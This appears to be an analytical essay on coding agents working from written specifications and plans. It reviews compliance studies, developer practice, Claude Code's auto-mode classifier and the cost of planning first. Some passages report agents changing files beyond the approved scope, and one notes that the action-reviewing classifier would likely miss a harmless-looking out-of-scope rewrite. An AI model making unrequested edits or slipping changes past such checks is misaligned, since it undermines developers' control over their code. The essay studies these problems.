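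The agent first wrote a specification that covered 110 files. In 14 further sessions, it compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections, which expanded the scope to 160 files. When the agent found nothing to correct in the last of these sessions, Abenhaïm froze the specification. The agent wrote the code, then spent 17 sessions comparing it with the specification and made 116 more corrections. It stopped after finding nothing to correct in two sessions in a row. Abenhaïm then ran the program for the first time. Nobody reviewed the code at any stage.

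The new feature worked the first time, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions. The project's existing unit tests also had no new failures. The work took three days and cost $2,430 in model fees.

Even after 14 rounds of checking against the code, the plan was incomplete. The specification listed 160 files, but the agent changed 189, so at least 29 of the changed files weren't listed. Abenhaïm doesn't classify these extra changes, so some may have been technically required and others unnecessary. Software that refused every undeclared write would have interrupted the work repeatedly, as in the Claim Plane test.

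The 116 corrections also suggest that a detailed specification doesn't ensure that the first attempt follows it, and that repeated comparison can find many of the deviations. Knowing when to stop comparing is harder. Three consecutive sessions found four problems each, the next found ten, and the last two found none. Because the counts varied so much, two clean sessions are weak evidence that no deviations remained, especially since the same model wrote and checked the code.

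Abenhaïm's company distributes AICode. The session logs are public, so other researchers can inspect the process, but they can't repeat it without the code, which is not public. The study shows that a strong model can complete a difficult change from a specification. Because it covers one task with no comparison, we can't tell whether the same model would have failed, or made more unwanted changes, without the specification.

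### How developers use specifications

To study ordinary practice, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development. They also analyzed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments and 266 active, popular repositories.

Most interviewees said specifications made agents more reliable. They described less debugging and rework, and longer tasks with less supervision, but they couldn't separate these benefits from improvements in the models over the same period. One interviewee preferred prompting the agent directly. A team on Reddit that had used the method for months concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

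Developers mostly wrote specifications for large new features and skipped them for small tasks, bug fixes and emergencies. An estimated 82% of the specifications in the repositories described new features. Simply comparing projects with and without specifications would therefore be misleading, because the tasks would differ too.

#### Two ways for code and specification to diverge

Most interviewees had seen code that didn't match the specification. Sometimes the agent departed from the specification while writing the code. One developer said that it "just goes off the rails". In other cases, someone later changed the code on purpose and forgot to update the specification.

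Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that sets login sessions to expire after 30 minutes. If the agent sets the limit to 60 minutes, it has deviated. If the team later decides on 60 minutes and nobody updates the specification, the code is right and the specification is wrong. An automatic comparison would show the same mismatch in both cases, so a person has to decide which one to fix.

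The amount of detail in a specification affects how soon it goes out of date. In the repositories, 77.6% of specifications described how to build the software as well as what it should do. Three quarters of these named specific classes, functions, files, data structures or library versions. Developers add such details because the agent may not be able to infer an internal interface or a team convention. But reorganizing the code can make the details wrong even when the intended behavior stays the same. Agents readily followed outdated instruction files in Xu and Wu's experiment, so an old specification could mislead the next agent that reads it.

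#### Who reads the specification

Most interviewees who used these tools but had not built one read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Those who read every specification in full typically worked in organizations where several people reviewed it together. The repositories contain little human discussion of the specifications, though people may have discussed them elsewhere. For 98.3% of the specification files, one person had made all the recorded changes, and bots had written 68.5% of the comments on specific lines.

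Agents drafted most of the specifications and often wrote the code and tests too. If an agent misunderstands the request, the same mistake can appear in all three, and the code will then match the specification and pass the tests. A person who reads the acceptance criteria might catch the mistake, which is why Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve these criteria even if an agent writes everything else.

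They also suspect that much of the benefit comes from developers working out what they want before handing over the task. To test this, they propose comparing three conditions on the same tasks: the agent receives a specification, the developer writes one but the agent never sees it, or nobody writes one. If the first two did equally well, the benefit would come from the developer's preparation rather than from the agent following the document.

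#### Few projects declare hard limits

Written instructions rarely come with limits that software can enforce. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public repositories. Only 31 files (0.5%) declared what the agent was permitted to do, compared with 33% of the files that define automated jobs on GitHub.

Madatha calls this result indicative, because the program that searched for the declarations was unreliable. Developers can also set limits in private settings that don't appear in a public repository. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most public projects rely on the agent to follow instructions.

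### Practitioners disagree about written plans

*Write and checkout the plan* (dein.fr) advises starting most sessions in planning mode and splitting the work into two pull requests, one for the plan and one for the code. Reviewers can then concentrate on the design while it is easy to change, and compare the code with the plan later. The plan may change as the developer learns more during coding.

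Anthropic's course on Claude Code similarly advises engineers to revise a plan until someone who never saw the conversation could implement it. The course also suggests tracking how often the finished code still matches the saved plan. That figure would be direct evidence of plan compliance, but the course doesn't report any results.

Others have given up on plan mode, including Nadeem (2026), who built a product around planning. The product, Nuanced, helped users settle open questions, produced a lasting specification and then implemented it. In *Plan mode is dead*, Nadeem argues that plans gave the agent precise instructions and helped people understand what they were building. Nadeem thinks better models are making the first purpose obsolete because they can explore a project and make reasonable assumptions. The second purpose matters "more than ever", but Nadeem thinks plan modes serve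 it badly.

Early users of Nuanced didn't much want to read its long, AI-written specifications. The team added a guided tour of the important parts, which gave people even more text to read. The product also made users finish planning before they could build, even though early attempts at building often raise new questions. Nadeem's account is good evidence that this kind of planning was unpleasant to use. However, the product's failure doesn't show whether its plans reduced mistakes, because a product can fail for many reasons.

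In *Claude CodeのPlan modeをやめてみる*, a Japanese article about trying to do without plan mode, Takeuchi (2026) reports a different problem, where the fault was in the approved plans. Claude Opus 4.7 produced long, plausible plans, and Takeuchi approved them without much thought. Each plan made sense by itself, but the plans didn't follow a common standard. The model followed them closely, so their inconsistencies ended up in the code. It rewrote functions that already existed elsewhere and passed data between parts of the interface in two conflicting ways.

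Takeuchi blames the missing standard rather than plan mode itself. For the next app, Takeuchi had Claude ask one question at a time, each with a recommended answer, and saved the decisions as short records for later work to follow. This took about 20 questions and 40 minutes. When Takeuchi wanted to let users pause a subscription, Claude also asked whether paused subscriptions should count toward monthly spending and trigger reminders. Takeuchi found it easier to keep new features consistent with earlier decisions, but warns that the records don't guarantee good code.

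timkellogg.me's *Plan Mode Is A Trap* (2026) objects that plan mode feels productive while it draws developers into needless complexity. That fits the astropy case, where discussion during planning led to unneeded changes.

The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Takeuchi still settles the design before coding, and Nadeem wants people to understand the work. Both mainly object to a long document that a model writes and a person approves all at once. Nadeem is probably right that stronger models need fewer instructions about ordinary coding. But some instructions will still be necessary, because even a very capable model can't infer a business decision that nobody wrote down. None of these writers counted errors or unrequested changes with and without a plan.

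### Claude Code's new default

On August 14, 2026, Claude Code made auto mode the default for new sessions on three of its subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier that reviews each action. The same classifier can check commands during planning, and it targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, had already switched from plan mode to auto mode in June.

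Anthropic made the change because people approved 97% of requests for individual actions, often apparently by reflex, so the change isn't evidence that the company found planning ineffective. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% stopped a dangerous command that the researchers had planted, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers became less careful over time, stopping about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so developers with more at stake might be more careful.

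Anthropic contrasts these requests with plans, and reports that users reject 39% of plans. People therefore seem to think more about a plan than about a single command. The rejection rate doesn't measure whether users reject the right plans, and some may reject a plan only because they want a small revision.

Anthropic's course describes an engineer who approves a plan and then lets Claude carry it out in auto mode. Replit's documentation says the coding product no longer has a separate switch for planning because its models now often propose a plan themselves, though users can still ask for one.

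The new default makes the plan and the final review more important. In auto mode, the developer doesn't approve each edit and may not look at the work between accepting the plan and receiving the finished code. The classifier is meant to stop dangerous actions, so it would probably allow a harmless-looking rewrite of the name function in utils.py.

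## What planning first costs in time and money

An approved plan isn't worth making if writing and reviewing it takes more work than fixing the mistakes it prevents. A fair comparison has to cover the whole job, because agents that plan first use time and money at different stages from agents that don't.

| Cost | Two-stage agent | Single-pass agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The planner explores the project and writes the plan | None as a separate step |
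| Human review of the plan | The developer reads, questions and corrects it | None |
| Coding | The coder carries out the plan and may have to reread files | The agent explores and edits in one session |
| Checking | The developer compares the code with the plan | The developer compares the code with the request |
| Replanning | The planner revises the plan when the coder finds a gap | The agent changes course by itself |
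| Rework | Someone fixes the mistakes that the plan didn't prevent | Someone fixes all the mistakes |

### A break-even calculation

Extra planning pays for itself when

E < (p₀ − p₁) × W

where E is its extra cost, p₀ is the probability that a task needs rework without it, p₁ is the probability with it, and W is the cost of the rework. E covers every row of the table except rework, so it shrinks if a plan makes coding or checking faster.

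The averages that Felder and colleagues measured give a worked example. Compared with ordinary plan mode, the WAYPOINT workflow took 9.8 minutes longer in review and 6.7 minutes longer in implementation, or 16.5 minutes in total. If rework takes 60 minutes, WAYPOINT has to prevent it in at least 16.5/60 = 27.5% of tasks. The answer depends heavily on how long rework takes:

| Time to redo a task | Share of tasks in which WAYPOINT must prevent rework |
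|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 55.0% |
| 60 minutes | 27.5% |
| 2 hours | 13.8% |
| 4 hours | 6.9% |

If a developer has to redo one task in five and each redo takes 60 minutes, WAYPOINT can't break even, even if it prevents all the rework. Each redo would have to take at least 82.5 minutes.

The 60 minutes of rework is an assumption, because the study didn't measure rework. Both workflows included a plan, so the calculation gives the extra time for more careful planning rather than for planning compared with no plan. The calculation also adds human time to machine time. If the developer does something else while the coder works, only the 9.8 minutes of review count, and the threshold falls to 16.3%.

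The developer's time usually costs more than running the model. Implementation cost 86 cents more per run with WAYPOINT, while 9.8 minutes of a developer's time would cost $9.80 at an assumed rate of $1 a minute. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding-agent sessions, puts the median cost of a session at $0.61. Halving that cost would save about 30 cents, the price of 18 seconds of the developer's time. The mean is $9.70 because a few sessions are extremely long, and cheaper models and shorter runs save much more money in those sessions.

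### Planning only when the first attempt fails

An agent that always plans first spends time and money on plans that many tasks don't need. *PaT* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans only if its first solutions fail. A model writes several solutions and a set of tests, and the system runs the solutions against the tests. If any solution passes every test, the system stops. Otherwise, a planner splits the problem into smaller functions, which the system writes in the same way and then combines. It gives up when the solution from a new plan passes no more tests than the last attempt.

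Suppose planning costs P, each coding attempt costs A, and a first attempt without a plan fails with probability f. Planning first costs P + A. Coding first and planning only after a failure costs A + f(P + A) on average, so it should be cheaper when f is below P/(P + A). If planning and coding cost the same, coding first should be cheaper when more than half of first attempts succeed.

The results fit this pattern. On basic Python exercises, where direct coding solved about 76% of problems, PaT cost about 60% as much as FunCoder, a system that plans first, and scored higher on average with all six models. On harder contest problems, the two weakest coders failed so often that PaT cost more than FunCoder, by 38% for Qwen3-4B and 54% for Llama-3.1-8B, though PaT also solved more of those problems.

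PaT works well with a cheap coding model because it uses the expensive planner only when direct coding fails. An 8-billion-parameter coder with a 32-billion-parameter planner scored 87.39% at 31% of the cost of using the larger model for both jobs, which scored 88.37%. But even PaT cost about five times as much as a single direct attempt on the basic exercises, partly because it tries several direct solutions before switching to planning.

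PaT is harder to apply to a real project than to the self-contained functions Yoon and colleagues used, where a failed attempt does no damage. In a project, the system would have to undo the failed attempt's edits before starting again. Tests also don't reveal most out-of-scope edits, so an agent could pass them on its first try, skip planning and leave unwanted changes behind.

COPE, which Lee and colleagues built to cut costs, also starts cheaply, with a small local model that both plans and codes. If all its programs fail the tests, a large paid model writes a new plan and the small model tries again. If that fails too, the large model writes the code. On 500 Python exercises, COPE with a 2.4-billion-parameter local model solved 66.4%, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4o alone. Its bill for the paid model was about 74% lower than with GPT-4o alone.

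The plans may explain little of that saving. A rival system that passed whole problems to larger models, without any plans, cost almost the same and solved 63.2%. COPE could also test several programs per problem, while GPT-4o had one attempt. The plans did save money in a separate experiment on mathematics problems, where removing them from COPE raised the cost by 25% and lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 71.2%.

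The bill doesn't include the cost of running the local model. COPE also took 2.35 times as long as GPT-4o on the mathematics problems. The 28.7% of problems that reached the last stage cost 1.25 times as much as asking GPT-4o directly, because the developer also paid for a plan that didn't help the small model enough.

### Expensive planners with cheaper coders

Some coding tools have built-in modes that use one model to plan and another to code. In the "architect" mode of Aider, an open-source terminal tool, one model describes how to make a change and a second, the editor, turns the description into file edits. Claude Code's opusplan setting uses Anthropic's more expensive Opus model in plan mode and switches to the cheaper Sonnet for coding. Wang and colleagues found that, on short problems, small models coding from a strong model's plans rivaled the strong model itself, which suggests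 that such pairings can work.

Whether planning first saves money depends on how providers charge. Providers store, or cache, text that the model has just processed and charge less when the agent sends it again at the next step. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic and OpenAI price lists in which cached text costs 2.5% to 10% as much as new input, and output costs five to six times as much as new input. Agents reread so much cached text that, even at this lower price, it made up 59.5% of the cost in *TraceLab*, while the model's output made up 11.2%.

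One model can't use another's cache, so switching models partway through a conversation adds a cost. Suppose the coder costs half as much as the planner, and cached text costs a tenth as much as new input. If the planner has built up a conversation of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), continuing with the planner costs the equivalent of 5,000 of its new input tokens per step. Switching to the coder costs the equivalent of 25,000 for the first step, because it has to read the whole conversation at full price, and 2,500 for each later step. Counting only the old conversation, switching saves money only after nine steps. In practice it saves money sooner, because new text and output also cost less with the coder, but a coder with only a few edits to make may finish before then.

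Starting the coder with only the written plan avoids this charge, but the coder may then have to reread files that the planner has already read. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) reports that reading used 76.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 67.5% of GLM-4.6's.

### PlanCompiler's large saving

*PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) reports that its planning system completed 92.67% of 300 data-processing tasks, compared with 67% for GPT-4.1 and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model charges for all 300 tasks were $0.36 for the planning system, $2.14 for GPT-4.1, and $18.39 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

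PlanCompiler's planner, GPT-4o-mini, wrote no code. It chose from 25 ready-made steps, such as reading a file or sorting a table, and supplied their settings. Ordinary software checked that the steps fitted together and assembled them into a program. The other two models had to write a whole script from the task description in one attempt, without the ready-made steps. The comparison was therefore not between the same model with and without a plan. None of the three models worked as a coding agent on an existing project.

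PlanCompiler's ready-made steps prevented some mistakes by design. About 45% of GPT-4.1's failures came from giving a column of counts a name other than "count", which PlanCompiler's counting step always uses. Planning didn't save tokens. On the simplest tasks, the planner used about 3,800 tokens per task and GPT-4.1 about 730, so PlanCompiler was cheaper only because its model, GPT-4o-mini, costs much less per token. The result shows what a strictly enforced plan can achieve when someone has already written and tested every step, but a coding agent that has to change unfamiliar code has no such library of steps.

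### When a cheaper coder doesn't save money

A coding model priced at a third as much per token stops saving money once it uses three times as many tokens, or sooner if the planner's cost is included. Weak coding models can easily reach that point by repeatedly trying to fix their own mistakes. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which failed attempts used more tokens than successful ones because of repeated file views and retries. In the Fortran translation by Dhruv and colleagues, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 cost about twice as much per file as Opus 5 in the same program.

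Long plans also cost more because the coder rereads them at every step. When cached text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, a plan that stays in the context for 100 steps costs 10.9 times as much as reading it once. Yang and colleagues measured a similar effect by giving agents relevant code from the project at the start of a task. A package of about 14,000 tokens, removed early in the run, cut the agents' reading and searching by 18% to 34% but raised the total cost by 33% to 42%, with no measurable gain in issues solved. Leaving the package in until the end raised the cost by 80% to 127%. A short version of about 1,200 tokens changed the cost by between −12% and +5%. The packages contained code, not plans, but a long plan adds cost in the same way, which is a reason for plans to point to code instead of copying it.

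A separate exploration stage can also use more tokens than it saves. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested SHERLOC, a system in which one agent finds the faulty code and passes its findings to another that repairs it. Depending on the benchmark and model, SHERLOC used between 0.85 and 1.33 times as many tokens as Claude Code working alone.

Checking also adds to the cost. *Tokenomics* (2026) found that code review used more tokens than any other stage in a multi-agent system. Repeated reviews, like those in Abdo and Brom's workflow, use even more tokens.

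Developers can't judge a pairing by trying it once, because one that looks cheaper on a single task may have used fewer tokens by chance. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) describes results from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) in which token use varied by a factor of up to 30 between runs of the same task.

### When a plan shortens the work

A plan can also save tokens by making clear when the agent can stop. In experiments by Sepidband and colleagues, Claude Code with the small model Haiku 4.5 used about two thirds of its tokens on SWE-bench tasks after its first edit, mostly to reread code and run tests. Their system, FlowPlan, makes the agent state how it will change a function's structure before editing, such as by adding a check before a certain line. After the edit, software compares the new structure with the plan. It also lists any changed functions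 that weren't in the plan, so it would have flagged the rewritten name function in the to-do example. If everything matches, the agent stops.

FlowPlan used fewer tokens than Claude Code alone on all three benchmarks, with no significant change in the share of tasks solved. This doesn't always lower the bill, because most of the tokens it saved were cheap cached ones. The last column of the table shows the cost estimated from the paper's token counts, assuming that, relative to new input, cached text costs a tenth as much and output costs five times as much. Both columns show FlowPlan's main version relative to Claude Code alone.

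| Model and benchmark | Tokens | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Haiku 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Haiku 4.5, SecBench | 0.68 | 1.13 |
| Sonnet 5, SWE-bench Verified | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Sonnet 5, SWE-bench Pro | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Sonnet 5, SecBench | 0.94 | 1.07 |

On SecBench, a set of security repairs, Claude Code alone needed only about 15 calls to Haiku, so FlowPlan had little work to cut, and its instructions and written plans cost more than they saved.

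The agent was better at following its plans than at writing them. Its edits matched its own plan in 91% of sessions, but the plan fully matched the project's actual fix in only 39% and partly matched it in another 21%. Some of the other plans were valid alternatives. But stopping as soon as the code matches the plan saves money even when the plan is wrong, and the developer then has to fix the mistake later.

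### Small, clear and reversible tasks

The break-even formula explains why developers often skip planning for small changes. A clear request is less likely to need rework, and a small, reversible change is easy to redo, but planning still takes some minimum time. One developer who tried WAYPOINT would use it for a new feature but return to ordinary plan mode for a small bug fix.

Suppose the due-date request has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong and fixing it would take ten minutes. Even a perfect plan would save only one minute on average, so the developer would have to review it in less than a minute to save any time. But some small changes are hard to undo. If a one-line change to a database has a 2% chance of destroying records that would take ten hours to restore, preventing that would save 12 minutes on average, which is enough time to read a short plan carefully.
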